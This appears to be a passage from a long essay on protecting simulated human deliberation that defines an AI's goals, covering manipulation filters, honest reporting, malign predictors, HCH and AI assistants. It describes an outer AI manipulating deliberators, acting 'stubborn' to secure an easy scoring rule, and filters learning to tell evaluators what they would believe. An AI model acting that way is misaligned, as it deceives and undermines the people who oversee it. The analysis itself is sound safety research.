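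Designers of a simulated environment could build the test into the definition. A thousand copies of a deliberator would each read a different message, and the outer AI's goal would refer to their average conclusion, though somebody would still have to choose the messages. The extra copies would use no compute because nobody has to run the deliberation, but they would make the result harder for the outer AI to predict.

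The test can also fail without an attacker. Christiano and colleagues imagine that people stay sane only in air of a certain composition and pressure, and that small changes make them go mad too slowly for anyone to notice. An AI that considered many possible atmospheres would find that people go mad in most of them. It would then treat the normal atmosphere as an exception, like the paperclip advertisement, and conclude that madness is the correct outcome of deliberation.

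One proposed remedy is to presume in favour of the average but let certain arguments override that presumption, such as the argument that a situation closely resembles the conditions to which humans are adapted. Under this proposal, the AI should not favour whatever would have happened by default, because that might include an adversary's work. When the AI isn't sure which changes are dangerous, it should move slowly and keep people away from some of them.

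This helps with air but doesn't protect a rare good argument. If only one book in a thousand would persuade you that fish feel pain, the test treats that book like the advertisement. When Dai asked about this, Christiano said that a working version would filter out anything that significantly changed your values unless you specifically wanted it. You would still get food, even though most arrangements of atoms you could eat aren't food, because you want to find it. You could also state preferences about which arguments to hear. But he said "you're on your own" if you can't define the difference between a friend helping you and a friend manipulating you, because he didn't expect this method to get the AI to work it out.

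Dai had thought the test was meant to let helpful arguments through and block only manipulation. He suggested making clear in the report that this would require additional ideas. As it stands, the averaging test might be a reasonable way to protect deliberators' existing values while they work on something else, but it is much less suitable as the main filter for people whose job is to improve those values.

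### Moral progress that the filter didn't predict

Filters could also affect what people are willing to say. People change their minds naturally, so a filter that models speakers has to predict how an uncompromised person's views would develop. If Dai reached an unexpected conclusion and wanted to discuss it with Christiano, Dai's own AI might warn him that mentioning it would make Christiano's AI more likely to judge him compromised and block him, now or later. Dai might then keep quiet. He feared that humanity's moral progress would come to depend more on the filters' predictions than on what goes on in human brains.

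In 1789, Jeremy Bentham wrote that the important question about animals was whether they can suffer. A filter with an accurate model of English opinion in 1779 would probably not have predicted this view. If it treated unexpected views as evidence of manipulation, it would have been more likely to block Bentham's ideas the more original they were.

Judging messages by their effects, as Christiano prefers, doesn't clearly avoid this problem. To detect that a series of messages has moved someone suspiciously far, the filter needs an estimate of how far honest discussion would have moved her. Christiano agreed that in the case Dai had in mind, his own proposal would look a lot like Dai's.

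Dai also thought that early mistakes could become permanent. People who notice that the filters' models are bad have to convince others, who can't tell whether someone is trying to improve the models or attack them. In a sealed environment, the filter might block a letter explaining what is wrong with it. Designers could reduce this risk by scheduling reviews of the filter in advance, so that a critic doesn't have to get a complaint past it first. The reviewers would hear the complaint, though they would still have to judge it.

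### Reflecting apart

Christiano suggested other options for people who can't tell helpful arguments from manipulative ones. They could reflect separately until they were wise enough to judge who was safe to talk to. They could talk only to people they trusted. Or they could make early agreements, for example not to use powerful AI advisers, though he thought the time for this was passing quickly.

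Separate groups could still trade or share practical news, as long as they didn't try to learn from each other about what matters. An attacker would then have to reach each group separately. But a group with bad habits of thought would also lose contact with the people most likely to point them out. Christiano worried about this in his proposals for protecting deliberation from competition. At present, a community that keeps making factual errors tends to lose influence to others, while a protected one could go on making them and still decide what happens to a large share of the world's resources. He still favoured protection, but he found it a bit scary to imagine a world where the only solution was to wait for someone to "snap out of it".

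Talking only to trusted people is simpler, but a trusted friend may be repeating something an attacker told him. Restricting contact this way also prevents good ideas from spreading. One participant in these discussions expected that small groups of people who trusted each other would still deliberate well, but that suspicion between groups would keep them from sharing what they learned.

Early agreements are meant to prevent a race. If two groups expect to negotiate later, each has a reason to become smarter more quickly so that it can manipulate the other, or at least avoid being outwitted. This may push both to hand over their thinking to AIs before they have good reason to trust those AIs. An agreement to go slowly would help both groups, but only if each can check that the other is keeping it.

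Reuniting the groups may be the hardest part. After a century apart, either group may have decided to target the other, and the other would have trouble finding out. Christiano considered having the groups share details of their histories, or having people from each group join new communities built for the purpose, with members whose origins everyone could trust. He called these approaches exotic and expected the process to be messy.

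Simulated groups would have an advantage here, because the designers could record everything their members said, and no group could select what other groups see. But nobody could read a century of conversation, so someone would have to summarize it, and the summary would need screening too.

The groups could exchange only their conclusions. If nine groups each sent a percentage for animals and the outer AI used the median, an attacker who controlled one group could move the result only as far as the next answer on either side. A 50-page letter would give the attacker many more opportunities to influence the result. But other groups would learn less from a number alone than from the reasons behind it, so exchanging only conclusions suits a final vote better than an early stage of inquiry.

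### Who controls the filter

Whoever controls the filter can influence deliberators without writing to them. Suppose 100 honest messages arrive, each shifting the reader's view by a random amount as before, and the filter blocks the lowest of every five. On average, all 100 together would have left her view unchanged, and the 20 blocked messages would have moved it down by about 23. The 80 that get through therefore move it up by about 23, as much as sending her 20 selected messages would.

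The controller is in much the same position as the prosecutor who chose which tests to order, except that the judge knew which tests the prosecutor had chosen. Deliberators could likewise ask for the blocking rule in writing, a count of blocked messages on each side of a question, and perhaps a random sample of those messages to read. The sample wouldn't settle whether the filter was biased, because blocked messages would also lean one way if the filter had correctly stopped a campaign. It would at least show the deliberators which arguments they weren't hearing, although some might be manipulative.

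The outer AI is the obvious candidate to run the filter, since it may be the only system with anything close to parity with the sources being screened, but it may also have a motive to abuse that role. Christiano and colleagues discuss a similar danger in their delegation scheme, in which an AI that tries to please people in the future might find it easier to manipulate them into being delighted than to gather the resources they need. If the outer AI is judged by the deliberators' approval, it has the same reason to let through whatever makes them easy to please.

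Christiano and colleagues suggest separating the person who evaluates a possible future from the people living in it, so that making those people easier to satisfy wouldn't improve the evaluation. In a sealed environment, a separate group would judge the outer AI's actions, and the deliberators whose messages it screens would have no say. This removes the simplest motive for manipulation, but Christiano and colleagues expect serious complications, partly because the evaluator may not want the same things as the people whose world she is judging.

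Giving each deliberator her own filter would spread the power around, as in Christiano's picture of everyone having automated systems to read their messages. Separate filters wouldn't help much if one company had trained them all on the same data. No arrangement is likely to be neutral between rival views. Christiano expected any way of protecting deliberation to benefit some people and harm others. For example, limits on persuasion hurt people who have a lot of money for advertising, or whose views sound best in a shouting match.

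### Whether the filter answers honestly

Even a filter with no bad motive may fail to report information it has. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on how far training can guarantee honest answers about facts that developers can't observe. For a message filter, such facts include whether a letter was one of five candidates and where it would lead the reader in five years.

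Friedl and colleagues define an answer as honest if the AI considers it the most probable one given what it has observed. During training, an evaluator rewards an answer if it matches the evaluator's own best guess. Friedl and colleagues are concerned that the AI may become an "evaluation simulator", which gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe. Christiano and colleagues described the same possibility informally in 2021.

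One theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict. Copying these mistakes earns more reward than answering honestly, so every AI that maximises the training reward will be an evaluation simulator. Another theorem covers evaluators who make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Training may still produce an evaluation simulator, because "give the true answer" and "give the evaluator's answer" lead to the same behaviour in training and so earn the same reward. They differ only on later cases that the evaluator would get wrong.

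Suppose a careful panel labels thousands of letters as manipulative or harmless, and developers train a filter to predict the labels. Even if every label is right, the filter may learn to predict what the panel would think rather than whether a letter is manipulative. It would then pass a letter subtle enough to fool the panel, which is the attack Dai described. If the panel regularly mistook unfamiliar arguments for manipulation, a capable filter would learn the same mistake, and ordinary training would produce the bias against new ideas that he feared.

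The paper's title sounds more final than its result. The theorem about perfect training shows that an evaluation simulator may emerge, but not how likely this is. It assumes that, for all the developers know, training could produce any AI that does best on the training cases, so it doesn't apply if they have good reason to think their method favours honest AIs. Christiano and colleagues tried several ways of favouring honest AIs, such as penalizing complicated or slow answers, and found a possible counterexample to each. Friedl and colleagues leave open whether looking inside the AI, instead of only at its behaviour, would help. The theorem about mistaken evaluators also assumes that the AI's answers affect nothing except its reward, which isn't true of a filter whose answers determine what people read.

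The paper implies that a perfect record in testing can't establish that a filter is honest, though it doesn't rule out an honest filter. The averaging test has the same weakness, since it relies on an AI's answers about what someone would have concluded in worlds that never happened.

Designers can rely less on a filter's honesty by asking it for predictions they can check. The filter could forecast how a deliberator will answer a particular question a week after reading a letter, and the designers could compare the forecast with her answer. If she is an emulation, they could try the letter on a copy first, though the copy would then have to live with the effects. A long record of accurate forecasts would be good evidence that the filter can predict short-term effects. It would be much weaker evidence that the filter can predict effects that take years to appear, and it wouldn't show whether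 the letter had brought her closer to X.

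## Computing power inside the environment

A deliberator who can't be sure her letters are trustworthy could work things out on a computer instead of reading them. For some purposes computing power is the safest channel, because nobody outside chooses what the computer prints and so there are no outside messages to filter. But a powerful enough computer can produce manipulative material even if no manipulator wrote it.

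### What needs no outside input

Mathematics gains the most from computing power. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which holds that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They used a computer to work through well over a thousand cases, and some mathematicians were uneasy about a proof that nobody could check by hand. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a proof in Coq, a language in which a program can check every step.

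People in a sealed environment could confirm this result by running the checking program on a copy of the proof. They wouldn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, but they would have to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means.

Simulations need more care, because they only show what follows from their assumptions. Deliberators who know the laws of motion can calculate an orbit precisely. But if they model how the summer of 1914 might have gone differently, the result depends on guesses about generals and railway timetables, and a faster computer doesn't make those guesses more accurate.

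No computer can supply news or a measurement that nobody has made, such as Christiano's example of the exact weight of Mars. Christiano doubted that this matters much, because deliberators can answer "do an experiment" when the outer AI asks what to do. The outer AI doesn't have the result either, so it would have to do the experiment anyway. That seems right when the missing fact affects only the next action, but it is less reassuring when the fact would have changed the deliberation itself, as early evidence that fish feel pain might have done.

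With an unlimited computer, deliberators could try to recover missing facts by brute force. They could simulate every simple set of physical laws and keep the worlds that contain a planet with exactly their library on it. This might fill in a lot of lost history, but many histories would fit the same books and would differ on what happened after the library closed.

### The most convincing of a million arguments

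The best-of-five attacker had to write five letters for every one he sent. A deliberator with a computer can subject herself to the same kind of selection on a much larger scale, just by asking it for the most convincing argument on a question.

Suppose the computer generates a million arguments and predicts how convincing she would find each one. An argument's appeal is its merit plus its charm, where charm is anything that convinces her without being a good reason, such as an error she won't notice. Merit and charm are independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 3 respectively.

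1. The variances add up to 1 + 9 = 10, so appeal has a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.16.
2. The largest of a million normal draws is on average about 4.86 standard deviations above the mean. The winning argument therefore has an appeal of about 4.86 × 3.16 = 15.4.
3. Merit supplies a tenth of the variance, so on average it supplies a tenth of any given score. The winner has about 1.5 points of merit and almost 14 of charm.

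| Arguments searched | Appeal of the winner | Merit of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 10.3 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 15.4 | 1.5 |

A longer search finds slightly better arguments here. She would not be harmed if she knew to discount every score by 90 percent. But she can't work out the discount without an independent measure of merit, and if she had one, she would search for merit directly.

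Rare tricks make a long search worse than a short one. Suppose one argument in 100,000 contains a trick that adds 100 points of charm, whatever the argument's merit. A million arguments will include about ten of these, and one of them will win, with an average merit of only about 0.5. A search of only a hundred arguments would almost certainly have missed the tricks and found an argument with a merit of about 0.8. The longer search leaves the searcher with a worse argument and much more confidence in it.

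In 2014, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described the same problem for a search through possible futures, with Christiano's indirect normativity in mind. He imagined an evil AI that must describe each future honestly and whose only choice is which ones to show. It would pick what he called a siren world. This world looks complicated and frightening at first, with a hint of something more. The longer you study it, the better you seem to understand your own values, and every doubt turns into a confirmation. Its suffering is in parts too complex for you to examine.

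Armstrong then removed the AI from the scenario. Siren worlds are among the possible futures, so a search through all futures will reach them even if nobody is looking for them. He also worried about "marketing worlds", which may hide no evil but contain whatever it takes to impress an inspector. For example, puppets that announce all day that they are happy will score higher on most tests than happy people, who don't do that.

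He thought more inspection couldn't solve this, because the search would then select for whatever passed every inspection. This is too pessimistic about ordinary charm, since if better checking halved the variability of charm in the example, the winner's merit would rise from 1.5 to 2.7. His argument is more convincing for tricks that get past every check the deliberators can think of.

His remedy was to search less hard, for instance by taking the first acceptable world or choosing at random among the acceptable ones. If the deliberator takes the first argument that scores in the top tenth, its merit averages about 0.55 and the chance that it contains a trick is about one in 10,000. She does as well as in the million-argument search with tricks, with almost none of the risk. One reader objected that lowering the standard doesn't make a world good in the respects nobody has checked, and indeed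 0.55 isn't much merit.

*Legitimate Deliberation* (2025) also warns against picking whatever people would endorse most strongly, because the winning option probably exploits a flaw in their judgment. It lists dozens of signs of trustworthy reasoning, including that nobody steered the reasoning toward a particular conclusion and that no equally good argument supports the opposite one. A deliberator can test the second sign by asking for the most convincing argument on the other side. If she finds both arguments overwhelming, she learns that this feeling is a poor guide to whether an argument is right.

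### Strangers inside a predictor

Deliberators will also want forecasts, such as what would happen to the people outside if the outer AI took their advice. The most general method in theory, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff worked out in the 1960s, considers every possible computer program. Each program that prints a string of 0s and 1s gets a weight of 2^(−L), where L is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. You discard the programs whose output doesn't match what you have seen so far, and use the weights of the rest to predict the next digit. After 0101, short programs that keep alternating outweigh longer ones that print 01011. No computer can do this exactly, because there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever print its next digit, but Christiano's unlimited machine could approximate it.

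In 2016, Christiano argued that agents living inside some of these programs might steer the forecasts. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets the argument out in more detail:

1. A program's weight depends on its length and ignores its running time. A short program that simulates a universe for billions of years can outweigh a longer one that answers at once.
2. Some short programs contain intelligent life. Xu considers Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. He guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes could specify a universe with intelligent beings and a way of reading digits from it.
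3. If the beings discover that their physics is simple, they can infer that their world is one of the programs in such a predictor. They work out which cells a short program would probably read, and take control of them.
4. They simulate other worlds to find people who use the predictor for important decisions. They then print correct predictions for those people, so their program keeps its weight while less accurate ones drop out.
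5. When a decision comes that they care about, they print whatever will lead to the choice they want.

A competing honest program needs a lot of length to pick out one particular observer in a large universe. Xu guesses that it takes at least a megabyte to specify an important decision that somebody is making with this predictor, so a thousand bytes for an alien universe adds little. The beings also gain by ignoring everyone whose decisions don't interest them. The plan to deceive adds no length to the program, because the beings think of it themselves.

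Nothing has to enter the sealed environment for this to happen. The deliberators' own computer generates the strangers along with the forecast.

Critics have attacked nearly every step. One pointed out that beings inside a program can't see its output. For every program that prints a 1 when a certain cell is on, there is an equally long one that prints a 0, so the beings can't tell which signal to send. Christiano replied that they could easily try many signals at once. Only a tiny fraction of the programs containing them would print what they wanted, but he thought this was much larger than the fraction of programs containing a camera that print what the camera sees.

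*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* argues that beings in a computable world would have influence over the ideal predictor but can't run it, so they can't simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate people who use a practical substitute, but they couldn't influence that substitute, because it would favour programs that answer quickly and a program that has to run a whole universe first is very slow. A commenter replied that one of ten experts advising a government can guess how it decides whom to trust without building a copy of the government.

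Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, came to take the argument more seriously after noticing that Solomonoff's weights don't account for the fact that someone must be making the predictions. The weights include the possibility that the digits come from the middle of a star, while hostile beings target only decision-makers, which gives them an advantage. But the beings' universe would have to be simple and produce life early, and they would need enormous computing power and a strong interest in other universes. Wyeth guesses that the predictor probably isn't hostile in practice.

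The problem may not depend on Solomonoff's method. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), David Matolcsi imagines an honest forecasting AI that people consult about whether to go to war with an alien civilization. They ask whether their president will approve of the decision ten years later. The AI calculates that simulations of this moment probably outnumber the real one, so it predicts whatever the simulators are likely to reward. Matolcsi thinks the people went wrong by asking for a plain probability, when they should care most about the cases where a great deal depends on the decision. He also concedes that the argument is unlikely to have practical consequences soon.

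Deliberators with ordinary computers can ignore these strangers. There are 2^80 programs of just ten bytes, about a million billion billion, which is too many for an ordinary computer to run, and most interesting universes would need longer programs. Nobody has ruled out the risk for a deliberator with an unlimited computer. She could avoid most of the risk by limiting running time, though that would also exclude a full simulation of our own universe.

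### Creating people by accident

A simulation detailed enough to predict people may contain people. A deliberator who runs every history that fits her library will simulate the plagues and wars it records, along with those of many worse worlds that never existed. Bostrom calls wrongs like this "mind crime". Dai's game, with its accidentally evolved creatures, would then pose a practical problem for her, which she might have to solve before she can safely use the computer to think about it.

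In the 2012 discussion of Christiano's design, one participant thought no moral person would recreate Earth this way. Nobody is supposed to run that deliberation, so perhaps the victims in the recreated Earth would never exist. But the deliberator wouldn't see it that way, and recreating Earth in an environment that designers do run would create real victims. She could use only models too coarse to contain anyone, if she knew how coarse they had to be.

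Simulated minds can also be dangerous to the person running them. Christiano wanted the deliberator to simulate the outer AI and set its score according to how it behaves. This gives the outer AI influence over the person who decides its goal, and the AI would benefit if she chose a number that was easy to make high. One participant called this a kind of reverse AI box problem, in which the deliberator's program shouldn't let the outer AI in. Christiano replied that the deliberator would let it in once she was powerful enough, since that was how she would control it. The participant still thought the outer AI should have no control over the people who define its goal.

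Large simulated populations could also affect the verdict. If the deliberators count everyone equally, they may direct most of the outer AI's resources to the people they have created. Dai raised the related possibility that, if human values are partly selfish, the deliberators might eventually realize this and have the AI look after them instead of us.

### One person with unlimited power

Christiano answered the worry that the deliberator would go mad in a box by saying that she would build herself a pleasant setting and a community. The critic who had raised the worry replied that someone who can have any experience she likes might start innocently, by creating an attractive companion, and end up in permanent artificial bliss. Because she has no deadline, she could put off the moral question forever.

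The critic also expected the outcome to depend heavily on her early choices, since the world she builds first will shape what she wants to build next. Making a whole environment from nothing might change her character as much as an untested psychedelic drug. The pleasant setting adds to the problem, because relieving her loneliness this way requires her to make many more early choices while she has nobody to discuss them with.

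Another participant thought the job was "far too hard for one person". She would have to create emulations of other people, organize them into a productive society, and keep their values from drifting, while also watching her own.

The person inside could also accidentally start a program that never finishes, which could hang the deliberation forever. Christiano suggested stopping anything that ran for more than about a million years, but he ultimately wanted her to be able to run computations of any length, and no program can recognize every endless loop.

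Dai's ready-made virtual environment deals with much of this, because its inhabitants have company from the start and the designers can ration the computing power. The designers could also start several groups in different settings and compare their conclusions. If a small early choice leads one group to a strange conclusion, the others will probably not reach the same one.

### Many people with a few days each

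Instead of giving one person unlimited time, designers could give many copies of her a little time each. Christiano developed this idea under the name "considered judgment". A person receives a question and has a few days to answer it. She can experiment, write programs and talk to friends. She can also consult a function J, which immediately answers any other question she puts to it. Let R[J] be the function that gives whatever answers she would reach with J's help. Then J is her considered judgment if

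J = R[J]

Consulting J gives her no reason to depart from J's answers. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists, as long as J is allowed to give random answers.

This can make an ordinary person very capable. For example, she can play perfect chess without thinking more than one move ahead. Suppose she is asked whether White can win from a certain position. If the position is already checkmate, she answers herself. Otherwise, she lists the legal moves and asks J about the position after each one. Her answer is right whenever the answers about those later positions are right. Since the answers about checkmates are right, so are the answers about positions one move earlier, and so on back to the original position. She needs an extra rule for games that keep repeating positions.

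The equation can also have bad solutions. If a text V made anybody who read it answer with V, then answering every question with V would satisfy J = R[J]. Christiano thought this extreme case unlikely, partly because the person answering can handle some questions without J's help, but he expected that harmful answers might still spread partially. He also noted that a brute-force search might find a solution that was persuasive but not accurate.

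Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH* describes the later version, which Christiano called his best precise model of a person's "enlightened judgment", though "a pretty problematic" one. In HCH, which stands for "humans consulting HCH", a person can ask questions of a machine that answers exactly as she would if she had the same machine. The copy she consults can therefore consult further copies, and so on. Someone choosing where to live could have one copy look at safety in each neighbourhood, another look at prices, and others combine their reports.

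One participant in a discussion of HCH compared it to an infinite bureaucracy, because its members do a vast amount of thinking but none of them thinks for long. This avoids several of the problems a lone deliberator faces. Each copy has one question and a deadline, so she is unlikely to go mad and has little time to build herself a paradise.

It is an open question whether the copies together would match one person who thought for ten thousand years. Christiano pointed out that a four-year-old wouldn't play good chess in this arrangement, because she wouldn't know which questions to ask. He hoped that adults are past some threshold, since they know to ask how to approach a problem before trying to solve it. If they aren't, they may fail at the hardest moral questions as the four-year-old would fail at chess.

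Arbital also describes versions that someone might build. In one, an AI predicts what the person would say. In another, an AI gives whichever answer would get the highest score from people who have the same AI to help them. Christiano thought the second was more likely to make full use of the AI's abilities. But it brings back the search for convincing arguments, because the AI selects each answer for its score.

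### Why the messages should be small

A copy in HCH still reads what other copies send her, and some of it might be manipulative. To defend against this, Christiano proposed limiting how much any one copy reads and splitting larger material among many copies.

A message of b bits has 2^b possible versions. With 20 bits there are 1,048,576, so even a perfect attacker can do no better than the best of about a million. With five bits there are 32. In the earlier example, the most convincing of 32 arguments has an appeal of about 6.5 instead of 15.4. Designers could also test all 32 messages on a copy beforehand, which they couldn't do for every possible page of English, since a page carries perhaps 3,000 bits and so has about 2^3000 versions.

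The limit only works if each reader starts fresh, since a hundred five-bit messages to the same person amount to one 500-bit message. The group can also go wrong even if no single member has been manipulated, because each copy might carry out a harmless-looking step of a bad argument that none of them sees in full. A commenter on *Legitimate Deliberation* thought a system could safely work out what a manipulator would say, as long as it kept the results away from any part of the system they might influence. Small messages help with that separation, but someone still has to decide what to pass on.

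According to Arbital, the more guarded the person is, the less capable the system. A good translator's feel for a sentence comes from years of reading, and she can't apply it to five bits at a time. Moral judgment may suffer even more. Denny would give up his piano if he vividly imagined the lives his money could save, but a small message can't hold a vivid picture. The same limit that keeps Carlsmith's novel from turning these readers into egoists also keeps any novel from making them kinder.

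### Experiments on splitting problems up

Ought, a research nonprofit, tested the idea with human participants between about 2018 and 2020. In one set of experiments, programmers each worked on a puzzle for ten minutes and left notes for the next person. In another, Ought wrote short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews, and showed each participant a single step without the review or the rest of the argument. Participants caught some false claims by spotting an implausible step, but they often disagreed about whether a step was valid. Ought called the method brittle even for arguments with only a few steps.

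Language models soon made larger tests possible. In 2021, OpenAI trained a model to summarize short passages of a book, then to summarize the summaries, until it had covered the whole book. People who had read the book rated the result as highly as an average human summary only about 5 percent of the time. The summaries often read like lists of events, as one would expect if no step uses the full text. In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic had models split questions into parts and answer each part separately. The models' stated reasoning then matched their answers better than when they reasoned through the whole question in one pass, but their answers were less accurate.

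The most impressive success came in November 2025, when Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had a language model solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs. This takes 1,048,575 moves, and one mistake can ruin it. Each copy of the model chose a single move and saw only what it needed for that move, and several copies voted at every step. They finished without an error. But the researchers had supplied a procedure that gives the right move in every position. Nobody has such a procedure for deciding whether Dai's creatures may be switched off, and Ought's participants couldn't agree on single steps in arguments about film reviews.

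## Whether deliberators may build or use AI assistants

A thousand copies of one person share her blind spots, so when none of them can tell whether a step in an argument is valid, they may want help from something that reasons differently. Here, an AI assistant is a program that produces its own arguments, advice or plans. A proof checker isn't one, because it only applies fixed rules to a proof that somebody else supplies.

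### The case for letting them have one

Some moral questions may be too hard for unaided people. Christiano and colleagues give the example of an alien form of life whose moral value we might be unable to judge without concepts that no human yet has. They answer that later generations can grow, change and build tools, including any kind of AI that people in 2021 might have considered building. Christiano and colleagues argue that if those generations can't solve the problem, there isn't really any hope of a solution.

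The argument for leaving the decision to our successors resembles step 3 of Good's proof. Anything we could do now, such as building an AI philosopher and asking it, they could do later with more knowledge, so we lose little by waiting. The argument fails if assistants are banned, because we could then do something they couldn't. It also assumes that an extra option never hurts the people who have it, which can fail in a group because any one member may take the option on everybody's behalf.

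One participant in the 2012 discussion of Christiano's design proposed using the deliberation solely to design a safe AI. A team of emulated researchers inside the sealed environment would finish the design, and the outer AI would hand control to the program they produced. The participant thought this looked easier than designing a safe AI beforehand, since the outer AI would only need to be able to hand over control. Until the handover, the outer AI would have no human values to guide it and might wreck the world outside.

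Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger, argues in a guest post for the research group Forethought that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. He thinks this would be much better than keeping humans in control or locking in today's values. If he is right, human deliberators should have at most a temporary role.

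*How is ARC planning to use ELK*, a discussion of the 2021 report and its publisher, the Alignment Research Center, contains the opposite view. In it, a defender of the centre's approach welcomes AI as a tool for moral deliberation, but says every proposal he has seen for replacing the process seemed really bad. He wants people to decide when and how AI takes part, instead of accepting its effects on their values because they must deploy it to stay competitive. A sealed environment is one of the few places where that choice would be easy, because the deliberators have no competitors and perhaps no deadline. They can do without an assistant for a century if they aren't sure about it.

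### A persuader inside the seal

A filter at the boundary can't screen an assistant that is already inside. In the experiments on deliberate persuasion, an AI changed people's opinions in about 15 minutes. An assistant might talk to the same deliberator every day for two hundred years, and it would learn which considerations persuade her. If she keeps the assistants she likes and discards the others, she will also be selecting for charm, as she did when she asked a computer for the most convincing argument.

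Building a safe assistant is also the problem that the environment was supposed to postpone. In *Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, Mitchell Porter mocked the plan as a program that asks an emulated researcher to solve everything. A researcher who then asks an assistant outsources the problem a second time and leaves it unsolved.

The deliberators would have some advantages over us, however. They could work slowly, and they could start with an assistant far weaker than the outer AI, because it wouldn't have to compete with anyone. But nobody outside could rescue them from a mistake. In a design that consists only of a mathematical definition, nobody outside could even switch the assistant off. One participant in 2012 pointed out that the plan assumes people with unlimited resources would learn to build a safe question-answering AI before they accidentally built a dangerous one. The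 participant found this assumption reasonable but thought it needed proof.

Designers could supply the assistant themselves, but they would have to solve the problem before the deliberation began, at least for an AI of that strength. They would also be tempted to use whatever capable AI they already had, which might well be a copy of the outer AI.

### The reverse AI box

The outer AI might influence the deliberators without sending them anything. Wei Dai raised this possibility in an April 2012 comment on Christiano's post "Formalizing value extrapolation". The outer AI in Christiano's design tries to raise the number that the people inside produce, and Dai asked whether it could use "acausal control" to make them choose a definition that was easy to maximize. Acausal control is influence through prediction, in which one party changes its behavior because it has worked out how the other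 would respond. On further thought, Dai considered this a pretty strong argument against indirect normativity in general, whatever the people inside were supposed to produce.

Suppose a deliberator is choosing a scoring rule for the outer AI. An excellent world is worth 10 to her, an adequate one is worth 4, and one where the AI fails or does nothing is worth 0. The AI can produce an excellent world with probability 0.6 or an adequate one with probability 0.95. She can set the standard at excellent or adequate, and the AI scores 1 if it meets that standard and 0 otherwise. One possible AI does its best under either rule, while another does nothing unless she accepts an adequate world.

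| | She demands an excellent world | She accepts an adequate world |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI | worth 6 to her, AI expects 0.6 | worth 3.8 to her, AI expects 0.95 |
| Stubborn AI | worth 0 to her, AI expects 0 | worth 3.8 to her, AI expects 0.95 |

If she simulates the AI and finds it cooperative, she will demand an excellent world. If she finds it stubborn, she will lower her standard, because 3.8 is better than nothing. The AI therefore gains by being stubborn, but only if she simulates it. If she would demand an excellent world without simulating it, being stubborn leaves the AI 0.6 worse off. She could also simulate it and refuse to give in, but she would have to stick to a policy that seems to hurt her when she applies it.

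The reply about a reverse AI box was a response to this worry. The participant who wrote it argued that the outer AI doesn't control the people inside if they don't listen to it, so they should take no input and produce their result blindly. The participant thought that simulating the outer AI would then be dangerous for the same reason as running any other hostile AI, and that Dai had therefore not found an additional problem.

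Christiano wanted the people to let the AI in once they were powerful enough. He expected them to watch the AI reasoning about them as they decided how to reward it. They could use the reward to shape its behaviour in detail, for example by encouraging it to replace itself with a different sort of agent.

The disagreement was partly about what "letting it in" meant. The outer AI is supposed to influence its score by acting well. The person who replied only wanted to prevent it from influencing the people who write the scoring rule. Another comment suggested that Christiano saw this distinction as a safety rule of thumb, which the people inside might drop once they knew enough theory to simulate the AI safely.

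Both positions seem reasonable, but for different periods. Deliberators who have just arrived should follow the reply and not look. They don't need to look to give the AI a good incentive, because they can promise a high score for an excellent world and let the AI predict that promise. But if they never look, they can't discover that their rule rewards something they had not imagined. Christiano's plan addresses this problem, provided they can tell when they have become powerful enough to look safely. An overconfident deliberator would presumably conclude this too early.

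Assistants make the reply's rule much harder to follow. A deliberator who asks an assistant what would happen under a certain scoring rule is asking it to predict the outer AI, and she may then respond to the outer AI's stubbornness without running a simulation herself. If the assistant is a copy of the outer AI, it already has the same dispositions and might favour an easy scoring rule even without a signal from outside. A ban on simulating the outer AI therefore has to cover questions to assistants, and designers have a good reason not to use the same system as both assistant and outer AI.

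### A ban

The simplest rule is to allow no AI assistants. Deliberators would keep their books, conversations and ordinary calculations, but they would lose whatever an AI could have shown them and might never know how much that was. If the right answer is as far beyond them as good chess is beyond a four-year-old, they could be satisfied with a wrong one.

No program can enforce a ban on AI assistants by inspecting every other program, because Rice's theorem implies that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave in some particular way. The designers could instead limit everyone's computing power, which is practical in Dai's virtual environment but conflicts with the unlimited machine in Christiano's 2012 design. Emulated people are already software, so a ban would also have to cover changes they make to copies of themselves. A deliberator who speeds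 up a copy of herself and edits out its doubts has made something close to an AI without designing one.

The first person to break a ban on AI assistants gains a large advantage, since everyone else has only human powers of argument. Even a very obedient population may eventually include someone who does. Suppose a thousand people deliberate for 500 years, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of secretly building an assistant. Over those 500,000 person-years, the expected number of breaches is 0.5, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39 percent.

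Dividing the same thousand people into nine isolated groups would help far more than asking them to follow the rule slightly more closely. Each group would have about a 5.4 percent chance of a breach. If the outer AI used the median of the nine conclusions, a bad actor would normally need five compromised groups to dictate the result, which has about a one in 20,000 chance of happening. This estimate assumes that breaches are independent, but if every group gets stuck on the same question and decides that only an AI can answer it, many of them might break the rule for the same reason.

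### A delay until agreed tests

Deliberators might accept a delay more readily than a permanent ban. They could agree not to use an assistant until it has passed certain tests, such as giving consistent answers to differently worded questions and admitting when it doesn't know. A delay does little harm in a hypothetical deliberation, but it does serious harm if people outside are dying while they wait for a verdict.

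Anyone who badly wants an assistant shouldn't write or grade the tests. Even honest examiners can't treat a perfect record as proof, since Friedl and colleagues showed that an AI trained to satisfy evaluators may learn to give answers they would believe. The final test could therefore be a trial in which the designers give the assistant to one isolated group of people for fifty years and compare that group's conclusions with those of several unaided groups. If the aided group reached a strange conclusion, the others would at least know which group had used an assistant, though they still couldn't tell whether that group had gone mad or learned something.

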